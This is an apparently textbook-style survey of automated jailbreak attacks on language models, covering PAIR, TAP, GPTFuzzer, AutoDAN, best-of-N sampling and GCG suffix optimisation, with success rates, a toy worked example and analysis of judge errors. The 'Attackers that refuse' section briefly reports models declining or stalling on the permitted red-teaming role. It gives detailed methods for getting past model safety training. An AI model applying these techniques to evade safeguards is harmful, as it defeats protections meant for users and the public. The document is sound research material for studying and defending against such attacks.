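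On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna, 73% with Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with GPT-4, but only 4% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, 3% with Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% with Claude 2.1. The "twenty queries" in the paper's title is an average over successful searches only, and for GPT-4 that average was 23.7. If each failed search used all 90 of its queries, PAIR used about 121 queries on GPT-4 per successful jailbreak.

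### TAP

In PAIR, each conversation follows one line of revision, even if the first idea was poor. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, let the search split and drop its weaker branches. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), has four steps in each round:

1. The attacker writes several revisions of every prompt still in the search (four, in their tests).
2. An evaluator model deletes revisions that no longer ask for the original information.
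3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. Otherwise the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts, each with its own history, for the next round.

The search ends after ten rounds if no prompt has worked. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes the method as beam search, a standard technique that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best. PAIR is the special case with one revision per prompt and no deletion.

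The first deletion step saves queries because it happens before any prompt is sent to the target. An attacker model often drifts off topic, for example from how to make onion soup to where to buy it, and the target's answer to the second question would be useless.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker in both:

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries |
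|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

These query counts include failed searches, as the Llama row shows, so they aren't comparable with Chao and colleagues' averages. The two papers also used different requests, attackers and judges. All the targets are now old, so the table is better evidence of the value of branching than of current risk.

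Two further tests on GPT-4 Turbo separated the effects of branching and pruning. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though the researchers ran the search 40 times for each request and counted any success. Without the off-topic check, success fell to 72% and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that success fell despite the extra queries because off-topic prompts sometimes took all ten places and pushed out every useful one.

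GPT-4 both guided the searches and judged whether they had succeeded, which weakens the comparison. The researchers also marked the answers by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and report a similar pattern.

### GPTFuzzer

PAIR and TAP start a new search for every request. GPTFuzzer (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looks for a template, a piece of text with a gap where any request can be inserted, so a good template is a universal attack. The method borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs and keeping those that cause new failures.

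The program starts with 77 human-written jailbreak templates, called seeds. In each round it picks a template from its pool and has ChatGPT alter it in one of five ways: write a new one in the same style, combine it with a second template, add text at the start, shorten it, or rephrase it. The program then puts a request into the new template and sends it to the target, and a judge marks the answer. If the template works, the program adds it to the pool; otherwise it discards it.

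Picking the next template involves a trade-off between reusing what has worked and trying what is still unknown. One rule that Yu and colleagues tested picks the template with the highest value of

r̄ + c · √(2 ln T / (n + 1))

where r̄ is the template's average success so far, n is how often the program has picked it, T is the number of rounds so far and c sets the weight of the second term. Suppose T = 100 and c = 0.5. A template with an average of 0.6 after 40 picks has a value of 0.84, while one with an average of 0.3 after only three picks has a value of 1.06, so the program tries the less tested one next.

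Even so, this rule tended to favour descendants of one early success. The final version of GPTFuzzer arranges the templates as a family tree and applies the rule at each branch. It sometimes stops at an older template instead of continuing to the newest, and it gives less credit for successes further down the tree. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template it found worked on 60% of 100 requests, compared with 55% under the simpler rule and 37% with random selection. The best human-written template worked on 20%.

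The 60% may overstate how well GPTFuzzer's best template works on new requests, because it was measured on the same 100 requests used in the search. That search made 50,000 queries, enough to test 500 templates on every request. In a fairer test, Yu and colleagues ran the search on three models together, then tried its five best templates on other models with 100 new requests. At least one of the five worked on more than 90% of the new requests with Claude 2 and more than 60% with GPT-4.

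The choice of seeds greatly affected the number of queries. The researchers took the 46 requests on which every human-written template had failed with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and allowed 500 queries for each. Starting from the five best human templates, GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46, with an average of 22 queries. Starting from templates that had never worked on this model, it succeeded on 21, with an average of 359. Much of the method's success therefore depends on the human-written seeds, though it can also produce working prompts from templates that had failed. A model trained to refuse known jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to altered versions of them.

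### The two AutoDANs

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also started with a human-written prompt, from the "Do Anything Now" family, and used a genetic algorithm to evolve new ones. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate prompts, scores each one, and combines and alters the highest-scoring prompts to make the next generation.

The main difference from GPTFuzzer is the fitness score. GPTFuzzer learns only whether an attack worked. AutoDAN measures how likely the target is to begin its answer with a chosen compliant opening:

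fitness = log P(opening | prompt)

This gives the search a score that can rise in small steps even while the target still refuses every prompt. The attacker needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients, so the method is grey-box, although Liu and colleagues describe their setting as white-box.

A language model first creates the population by rewriting the original prompt many times. The fittest prompts pass unchanged into the next generation. The program picks parents for the rest at random, with chances proportional to e raised to the fitness, which equals the probability of the opening because the fitness is its logarithm. A prompt that makes the opening 0.4% likely is therefore four times as likely to become a parent as one that makes it 0.1% likely. Pairs of parents swap sentences, and the language model rewords some of the results.

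The program also searches over individual words. It gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, smooths this with the word's score from the previous round, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words. Without this word-level search, the program got stuck on prompts that swapping sentences could not improve.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 520 requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the original prompt succeeded on 2% and AutoDAN on 61%, counting an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. AutoDAN's rate was 66% when a language model instead checked whether the answers addressed the requests. Liu and colleagues left out Llama 2's system message in these tests, and they report that the search does poorly when the model has a strong one. The human-written starting point again mattered. A basic version of the algorithm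 succeeded on 27% of requests when it started from a plain instruction to answer everything, and on 42% when it started from the public jailbreak.

A second method is also called AutoDAN. It comes from *AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), by Zhu, An, Huang and others. It also produces readable prompts, but it uses gradients and builds them from scratch instead of starting from a human-written jailbreak. A result for "AutoDAN" is therefore of little use unless the paper identifies the method.

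### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest of these methods needs no attacker model. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) takes a harmful request, shuffles some letters inside its words, changes capitals at random and alters a few characters, while keeping the request legible. It sends the result to the target, has a judge mark the answer, and repeats this with new random changes until one works or it reaches N attempts.

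The experiment used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts, the rates were 50% and 41%. Sending each request once, unmodified, succeeded on 0.6% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Part of this comes from repetition, since a model that samples its answers will sometimes comply by chance. But the random changes also raised success over 500 attempts by a factor of 3.5 to 22, depending on the model, compared with repeating the plain request. The successful prompts were unreliable, producing a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when sent again. Best-of-N seems to work by finding prompts that make compliance somewhat more likely and trying enough of them that the model eventually complies with one.

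It also combines well with other attacks. When Hughes and colleagues added it to a prompt full of made-up exchanges in which the assistant complies, the combined attack reached a 74% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 274 attempts instead of about 6,000.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The earlier formula for at least one success in N independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, gives about 87% when p = 0.02 and N = 100. If 2% is the average success rate over a set of requests, 100 attempts at each will break about 87% of them only if they are all equally hard. If half have p = 0.04 and half have p = 0, the average is still 2%, but the attack succeeds on about 98% of the first half and none of the second, or about 49% overall.

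Real requests are spread more widely than this. The table below compares two sets with the same average. In the first, every request has p = 3.7%. In the second, a third of the requests have p = 10%, a third 1% and a third 0.1%.

| Attempts | All requests equally hard | Three levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 31% | 25% |
| 100 | 98% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 88% |
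| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The mixed set takes far longer to break because the attack succeeds on the easy requests early and then has only the harder ones left. Nearly all the progress between 100 and 1,000 attempts comes from the two harder groups.

For a single request, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with N. Hughes and colleagues found that success over a whole set of requests rose much more slowly, roughly as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) showed that the two results are compatible, because averaging many exponential curves produces a power law if the set contains enough requests with very small p.

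Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecast. They assume that p varies over requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The success rate after N attempts then follows from the rate after a smaller number n:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

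The exponent α depends on how many very hard requests the set contains. If an attack reaches a 60% success rate after 100 attempts, the predicted rate after 1,000 is 87% with α = 0.5 and 75% with α = 0.2. In tests, forecasts based on 100 attempts predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simple baseline.

A ranking of attacks by single-attempt success may be wrong for an attacker who can try many times. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes had a lower success rate than an attack called ADV-LLM after one attempt, but a higher one by the fifteenth.

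### What the hardest requests do to the curve

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation. In this model each request has a barrier E, and one attempt gets over it with probability p = e^(−E), so a barrier of 4.6 means p = 1%. Barriers vary over requests along a bell curve. After N attempts the share of requests that have not yet given way is roughly

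average over requests of exp(−N · e^(−E))

After N attempts, the requests just starting to succeed are those with a per-attempt success probability p close to 1/N, or equivalently E close to log N. Easier requests have already succeeded, and much harder ones rarely have. If E follows a bell curve, there are fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires, so the failure rate drops increasingly faster than a power law as N grows.

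Similarly, the failure rate in the three-level example falls from 96% to 75%, 42% and 12% with successive tenfold increases in N. The proportional cut grows each time, whereas under a power law it would stay the same. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 within 1,000 attempts.

Eventually only the hardest request in the test set is left, and the curve becomes a plain exponential again. Biroli attributes reports of this change to small test sets, since a larger set would contain even harder requests and delay the change.

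Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 variations of each of 400 requests, then predicted the results for 10,000 variations. On two Qwen2.5 models, these forecasts were more accurate than those from Feng and colleagues' method. The theory also fits the earlier findings of Hughes and colleagues that GPT-4o's curve bent away from a power law and that their forecasts were too low for the models that proved easiest to break. But Biroli tested only open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider cannot do to a closed model. The theory does not cover PAIR or genetic algorithms, where each attempt depends on earlier ones.

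The spread of difficulty across requests therefore matters to developers as well as the average. If every request had p = 1%, ten attempts would break about 10% of them and 1,000 would break nearly all. The three-level set has the same average barrier, but more of its requests are broken after ten attempts (25%) and fewer after 1,000 (88%).

### Attackers that refuse

PAIR and TAP need an attacker model that will write attacks, and safety training can interfere with this. Chao and colleagues tried three attackers against Vicuna. Mixtral, an open-weight model, succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna itself on 78%, and GPT-3.5, the largest of the three, on 69%. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and its trouble keeping its output in the required format.

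*ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents a multi-turn attack, reports that most of the instruction-tuned models it tried as attackers refused the role. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes refused outright and ignored the required format, so the program could not read its output and stopped. At other times it followed the format but never wrote a real attack, and it and the target had a long, harmless conversation. The second failure is worse for a researcher because an unwatched test would record it as a success for the target's defences. The paper ended up using only attackers from the Qwen-3 family.

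The attacker model's ability also matters. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A willing but weak attacker model may therefore be a poor test of a strong target.

### Judges that misscore

The judge's verdicts determine when these searches stop, so its mistakes affect the results. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three people on 100 answers. GPT-4 agreed with the majority most often (88%), but it misclassified 16% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, because its false-positive rate was only 7%. However, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so PAIR's published success rates may be too low.

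More often, the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, because a search can exploit its errors. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) corrects for this by having people check a sample of the answers that the judge flagged. If a share q of the sample is harmful, and the judge flagged k answers to one request, the chance that at least one of those k is harmful is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

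This correction can be large. Biroli had people audit two judges on answers from a small Qwen model. Only 14% of the answers that one judge flagged were harmful, against 79% for the other. With q = 14%, one flagged answer gives a 14% chance of a real jailbreak, and five give a 53% chance of at least one, if the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake on similar answers, extra flags add much less. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also finds that a single positive verdict is weak evidence for attacks that rely on repeated sampling, such as best-of-N. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested small models, concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

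Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand, which removed false successes but introduced a smaller error. The search for each request stopped once an answer was flagged, so if they reclassified that answer as harmless, the request counted as a failure even though more attempts might have succeeded. They think this explains why some of their curves appear to level off.

### Searches that repeat themselves

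Making many attempts helps little if they are all alike. When Chao and colleagues let PAIR's conversations run beyond 50 rounds, the attacker got stuck in loops and success fell, which is another reason to prefer many short conversations. GPTFuzzer's templates often share phrases and structure because they are derived from the same human-written seeds. Yu and colleagues warn that this similarity makes it hard to discover new kinds of attack, and that a provider may block an account for sending as many queries as GPTFuzzer does.

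Repetition can also go unnoticed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that one of their own best-of-N tests had in effect made the same attempt 100 times. The prompt never changed, and they had set the target to choose its most probable token at every step, so its answers could hardly vary. The formula for N attempts doesn't apply to such a test. They fixed it by letting the target sample its answers, and they recommend checking for repetition by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by N. In their corrected main tests, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio doesn't always indicate this problem, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same stock refusal each time.

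## Gradient-guided token search: the GCG algorithm

PAIR, GPTFuzzer and best-of-N sampling get information about the target model only from its responses. An attacker with white-box access can also use the model's gradients. Researchers first used gradients to attack image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and a person may not see the difference.

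Text doesn't allow such small changes, because there is no token partway between "soup" and "soap". There are also too many combinations to try them all. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) gives the example of 25 free positions and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which allows 10¹²⁵ sequences. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients to choose which few of these to try.

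### From HotFlip to GCG

Tokens are discrete, but a language model first converts each one into a list of numbers, its embedding, and every later step is differentiable. The conversion is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, by the table of embeddings. This selects the current token's row. If we let the vector's entries take any value between 0 and 1, we can compute a gradient for each entry, which estimates how the loss would change if the input contained slightly more of that token.

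Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this estimate to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. If J is the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, the estimated effect of changing character a to character b is

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the one-hot entries for the two characters. One forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, are enough to rank every possible change. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" moved a news story from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Whole words were harder to attack, because changing "good" to "bad" in a film review also changes the correct answer. With rules to preserve the meaning, the method fooled a classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

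Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed *AutoPrompt* for a different purpose, to find out what language models had learned in pretraining. They added the same few "trigger" tokens to every text and searched for triggers that made the model fill in a blank with the right label. At each step they used the gradient to shortlist k replacements for one trigger token, ran the model with each and kept the best. These extra runs matter because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a token is a large one. The best prompt for RoBERTa, a 2019 model, was meaningless to a reader, but with it the model classified 91% of film reviews correctly.

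*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which adapts AutoPrompt to attack chat models. Earlier automatic attacks on such models had mostly failed. Zou and colleagues suspect this was because researchers were still thinking in terms of classifiers, where an error on nonsense text proves little. In a jailbreak, the attacker can add any tokens, including nonsense, because no addition makes a harmful request right to answer.

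### The loss, and why it covers only the opening

GCG leaves the request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix after it. The attacker chooses a target opening for the answer, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for onion soup" for the cooking assistant. For a request q, a suffix s and an opening t made up of the tokens t₁ to t_H, the loss is

L(s) = −log P(t | q, s) = −Σₕ log P(tₕ | q, s, t₁, …, tₕ₋₁)

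A loss of 6.9 means that the opening has a probability of 0.1%, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%.

Ideally the loss would cover the whole answer. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write the ideal version as

−log Σ P(y | q, s)

where the sum runs over every harmful answer y. Nobody can compute this, because there are far too many such answers. The attacker could instead aim for one complete answer written in advance, but Zou and colleagues give two reasons against it. The target might be much likelier to give some other harmful answer, and a suffix built for one answer would be of no use for other requests. An affirmative opening leaves the rest of the answer free. They expected a model that had begun to agree to carry on, which fits the later finding of Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens.

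The first token of a response often separates refusal from compliance. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that all 300 refusals it collected from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech, began with "I'm", while none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". Zou and colleagues made the target opening repeat the request because a suffix optimized only for "Sure" could succeed by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead.

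### One iteration

The search starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The program runs the model forwards and backwards once, which gives the gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, it shortlists the k tokens with the most negative gradients, which promise the largest falls in the loss.
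3. It draws B replacements at random from all the shortlists together. Each candidate is the current suffix with one token changed.
4. It runs the model on every candidate and computes the exact loss.
5. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, show that the gradient for token v at position i reduces to a simple product:

gᵢᵥ = ∇ᵢL · e_v

Here e_v is the embedding of v, and ∇ᵢL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding at position i. The program therefore needs only one backward pass, followed by one multiplication per token.

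With a suffix of 20 tokens and k = 256, the shortlists contain 5,120 possible replacements. A batch of B = 512 tests a tenth of them, and calculating the exact loss for each candidate takes up most of the computation. The last step picks the candidate with the lowest loss without comparing it with the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next.

### A worked example

Suppose the aim is again to make a model begin its answer about the capital of France with "marmalade". The suffix has three positions and the vocabulary five tokens, which allows 125 suffixes. Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but here each token has just one: "the" is 0, "cup" is 1, "toast" is 2, "jar" is 3 and "orange" is 4. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the embeddings at the three positions, let the loss be

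L = 7 − 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₁² − x₂ + 0.1x₂² − 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₃²

The search starts from "the the the". All three embeddings are 0, so the loss is 7 and "marmalade" has a probability of 0.09%. The gradient at this point is −1.5 for the first position, −1 for the second and −0.2 for the third. A linear estimate uses these slopes and ignores the squared terms. The table gives the estimated and exact loss after each replacement.

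| Position | "cup" | "toast" | "jar" | "orange" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 / 6.0 | 4.0 / 6.0 | 2.5 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 9.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 / 6.1 | 5.0 / 5.4 | 4.0 / 4.9 | 3.0 / 4.6 |
| 3 | 6.8 / 6.9 | 6.6 / 7.0 | 6.4 / 7.3 | 6.2 / 7.8 |

With k = 2, the shortlist at every position is "jar" and "orange". Suppose the program draws a batch of four: "orange" at position 1, "jar" and "orange" at position 2, and "jar" at position 3. The linear estimate ranks "orange" at position 1 first, with a predicted loss of 1.0, which would make "marmalade" 37% likely. The exact loss is 9.0, worse than at the start, so GCG rejects it and chooses "orange" at position 2, which lowers the loss to 4.6 and raises the probability of "marmalade" to 1%.

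An attacker who made the top-ranked swap without checking its actual loss would have made the suffix worse. AutoPrompt would have computed the exact loss for each of its candidates, but only at one position. If it had picked position 1 or 3, neither word on its shortlist would have lowered the loss.

The shortlist at position 1 also leaves out "cup" and "toast", the only words that help there. GCG can still reach one of them indirectly. Suppose the best candidate in the next batch is "jar" at position 1, which leaves the loss at 4.6. GCG accepts "jar" because a swap doesn't have to improve the loss. The slope at that position is now +1.5, so tokens with small embeddings rank higher and "cup" enters the shortlist. Choosing "cup" lowers the loss to 3.6 and makes "marmalade" 2.7% likely.

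### How much the gradient helps

In a real model, the estimate can also fail because of direction. Xu and colleagues point out that their formula multiplies how well a replacement token aligns with the gradient by how far it moves the embedding. A distant token can therefore rank above a nearer, better-aligned one, even though its longer step may raise the loss.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured the quality of the gradient estimate on the harmless task of finding prompts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B. Among GCG's shortlisted candidates, those that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over the gradient ranking, though the top ranks contained more than their share of the largest improvements. The gradient therefore seems to be a noisy guide that occasionally finds an unusually good replacement. It also undervalued some useful tokens,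 mostly punctuation and formatting.

The result also depends on chance, because each batch is random. When Cardoso and colleagues started several runs from the same prompt, the median gap between the best and worst final activations was 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model resists the attack.

Checking the exact loss of candidate replacements may contribute more to GCG's success than the gradient. In tests on prompt injection, Pandya and colleagues found that, on average, gradient-guided search lowered the loss barely faster than the same greedy search without gradients. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a predicted one. The prediction need not be exact, since the attack still uses the true loss to choose which token replacement to keep.

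### One suffix for many requests

A universal suffix has to work on many requests, so GCG adds up their losses. For requests q₁ to q_m, each with its own target opening, it minimises

L₁(s) + L₂(s) + … + L_m(s)

To make the shortlists, the program also adds up the gradients, after limiting the size of each one so that no single request dominates the choice. At the exact check, a replacement that lowers the loss by 2 on one request and raises it by 0.5 on each of three others still reduces the total by 0.5, so the program can choose it even though it raises the loss on most of the requests.

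Zou and colleagues found that adding requests gradually worked better than starting with all of them. Their program begins with one request and adds another each time the suffix succeeds on every current request, continuing from the same suffix.

One search can target several models in the same way, with the sum running over models as well as requests. This is simplest when the models use the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, because each model's gradient then has one entry for each token in a shared vocabulary and the gradients can be added directly. Attacks that optimise the embeddings themselves can't add gradients this way, because each model has its own embeddings. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna together, and in another run on Vicuna and a similar open-weight model, Guanaco. Some of these suffixes also worked on closed commercial models.

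### The AdvBench experiments

To test GCG, Zou and colleagues made AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours. The strings average 16 tokens, and the target model has to reproduce them exactly. A behaviour is an instruction, and the attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to follow it. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours by hand and had a version of Vicuna without safety training generate more from these examples.

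The experiments compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA. Each method optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps. GCG and AutoPrompt both used a batch of 512 and a shortlist of 256. The targets were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had much more safety training than Vicuna. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the success rate on Vicuna first, then on Llama 2.

| Method | Exact strings | Separate suffix for each behaviour | One suffix, 25 training behaviours | Same suffix, 100 new behaviours |
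|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
| PEZ | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% / 3% | 95% / 45% | 96% / 36% | 98% / 35% |
| GCG | 88% / 57% | 99% / 56% | 100% / 88% | 98% / 84% |

Vicuna was so easy to attack that AutoPrompt did nearly as well as GCG. On Llama 2, however, GCG's universal suffix succeeded on 84% of new behaviours, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

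Oddly, on Llama 2 a single GCG suffix for 25 behaviours succeeded more often than suffixes optimised separately for each behaviour, possibly because adding up gradients from many requests cancels some of their noise. Chance may also account for part of the gap, since the two tests used different numbers of behaviours and a universal suffix comes from only one run.

The new behaviours were also not very different from the training ones, because a single model had generated most of AdvBench from a small set of examples. The 84% is therefore good evidence that the suffix worked beyond the 25 requests used to build it, but weaker evidence that it would work on requests of a different kind.

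### Why the other methods did worse

AutoPrompt and GCG use the same gradient and the same number of exact loss evaluations, but AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position per step. If that position has no good replacement, the step is wasted. Because AutoPrompt's shortlist has only 256 tokens, a batch of 512 candidates must also contain repeats. GCG spreads the batch over all 20 positions, with about 26 candidates each, and can choose the largest improvement among them.

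When the task was to make Llama 2 output an exact string, so that the loss directly measured progress, GCG ended with a loss of 0.3, compared with 0.9 for AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues describe the change from AutoPrompt to GCG as seemingly minor and its effect as surprisingly large.

PEZ and GBDA treat the suffix as continuous during the search and turn it into tokens afterwards. PEZ keeps an adjustable vector at each position. Before computing the loss, it replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding, then uses the resulting gradient to adjust the original vector.

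GBDA is based on a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, describe in detail. Each position has a list φ of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts the scores to weights by

w = softmax((φ + g) / τ)

where g is random noise, τ is a temperature and softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1. The model receives the weighted average of all the token embeddings. As τ falls, the weights concentrate on a single token.

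Converting the result to tokens is the difficult part. Zou and colleagues found it fairly trivial to attack a model when they could choose any embeddings, but such embeddings usually match no real tokens, and public chat services accept only text. Cakar and colleagues call the performance lost in the conversion the "projection gap". On Llama 2, PEZ ended with a loss of 4.5 on exact strings and GBDA with 5.0, so neither made the target text likely. Continuous methods may still work, since Cakar and colleagues report that their own version, which lowers the temperature gradually, was faster and more successful than GCG.

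### Low loss without a harmful answer

GCG can reach a very low loss and still not produce a jailbreak, because its loss measures only how likely the model is to produce the target opening. As with prefilling, whether the answer is harmful also depends on what follows the opening. If only 10% of answers with that opening give harmful help, raising the probability of the opening from 50% to 99% increases the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 9.9%.

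In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a suffix found by GCG that made Gemma 1.1 7B start with the target opening more than 60% of the time, but the model completed the answer harmlessly. They call GCG's objective "inconsistent" because improving it does not necessarily improve the attack.

Zhu and colleagues studied this gap on a larger scale, running 800 GCG attacks on four models with 50 highly harmful requests and labelling every answer by hand. The attacks with the lowest losses met fewer direct refusals, but more than 80% of them still failed. Instead of refusing, the models often gave answers that were incomplete (stopping soon after the opening) or unfaithful (off topic, vague or unrealistic). One request used "plant" in the sense of hiding a bomb, and the model replied with sarcastic gardening advice.

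In their main experiment, which used an automated judge, the failures differed widely between models:

| Target | Harmful answer | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

On Llama 2, most failures were direct refusals, which a better search could reduce. Lengthening the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens doubled Llama 2's success rate to 26.1% but made little difference on the three newer models, where rates were between 9.5% and 16.5%. Zhu and colleagues also prefilled the opening of the response, which made the search unnecessary, but the newer models still often gave incomplete or unfaithful answers. The researchers suspect that developers had trained these models to recover after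 a harmful opening, as Qi and colleagues had proposed.

Zhu and colleagues reported a 13.0% success rate on Llama 2, far below the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for separate suffixes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues selected especially harmful requests and required complete, realistic answers. A looser standard would have raised their success rates considerably. On Gemma 2, the true rate was about 10%, but it was nearly 40% when measured with existing automated judges.

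A check for refusal phrases can be just as misleading. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) ran GCG for 250 steps on each of 22 requests. On Gemma-2-2B, 8 of the 22 answers passed the phrase check, but a classifier trained to recognise harm classified only 3 as harmful. On Qwen3-1.7B, all 22 passed the phrase check, and the classifier classified 11 as harmful.

Judges also need to read far enough into an answer to catch a late refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which studies a defence rather than GCG, collected 31 answers that complied in their first clause and declined later. The refusal began after a median of 22 tokens, so a check of the first 20 would have missed it in at least half of the answers.

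GCG's low success rates on Llama 2 and Llama 3 came partly from its fixed target, the opening it tries to make the model produce, so they can't be taken as a measure of how safe those models were. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) notes that safety-trained models are unlikely to begin with a stock phrase such as "Sure, here is", and often refuse even after repeating it. Llama 3 tends to begin with "Here". When Zhu and colleagues selected an opening to suit each model and request, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 12.8% to 54.6% with the same suffix length. Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed target with a judge's harm scores for sampled answers, which roughly doubled GCG's success on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Neither change altered how GCG chooses replacement tokens.

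## Later token optimisers, transfer between models and detection

Most successors to GCG keep its basic step but change one part of it. In that step, GCG uses a gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, then chooses among them by computing their exact loss. *Claudini* (2026), a study of AI agents that design attack algorithms, collected 33 token-search methods published since 2019. Of these, 21 search directly over tokens, eight optimise a continuous version of the suffix, and four use no gradients.

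### Changes to GCG's gradient and loss

Several methods try to make the gradient a better guide. MAC adds momentum, which means that it ranks replacements by a running average of the gradients:

mₜ = μ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ) · gₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient at iteration t, and μ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the earlier average to keep. A token that looks promising in most iterations can then stay on the shortlist despite one noisy gradient. I-GCG rescales parts of the gradient as it passes back through the model's layers. Probe Sampling screens candidates with a smaller model, so fewer need to be run on the target model.

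Other methods change the loss. DeGCG alternates between the first token of the target opening and the whole opening. TAO-Attack, by Xu and colleagues, begins with a loss that also covers refusals:

L = −log P(opening) + α · log P(refusal)

Lowering this loss makes the opening more likely and a predefined set of refusals less likely. The weight α sets how much the second goal counts.

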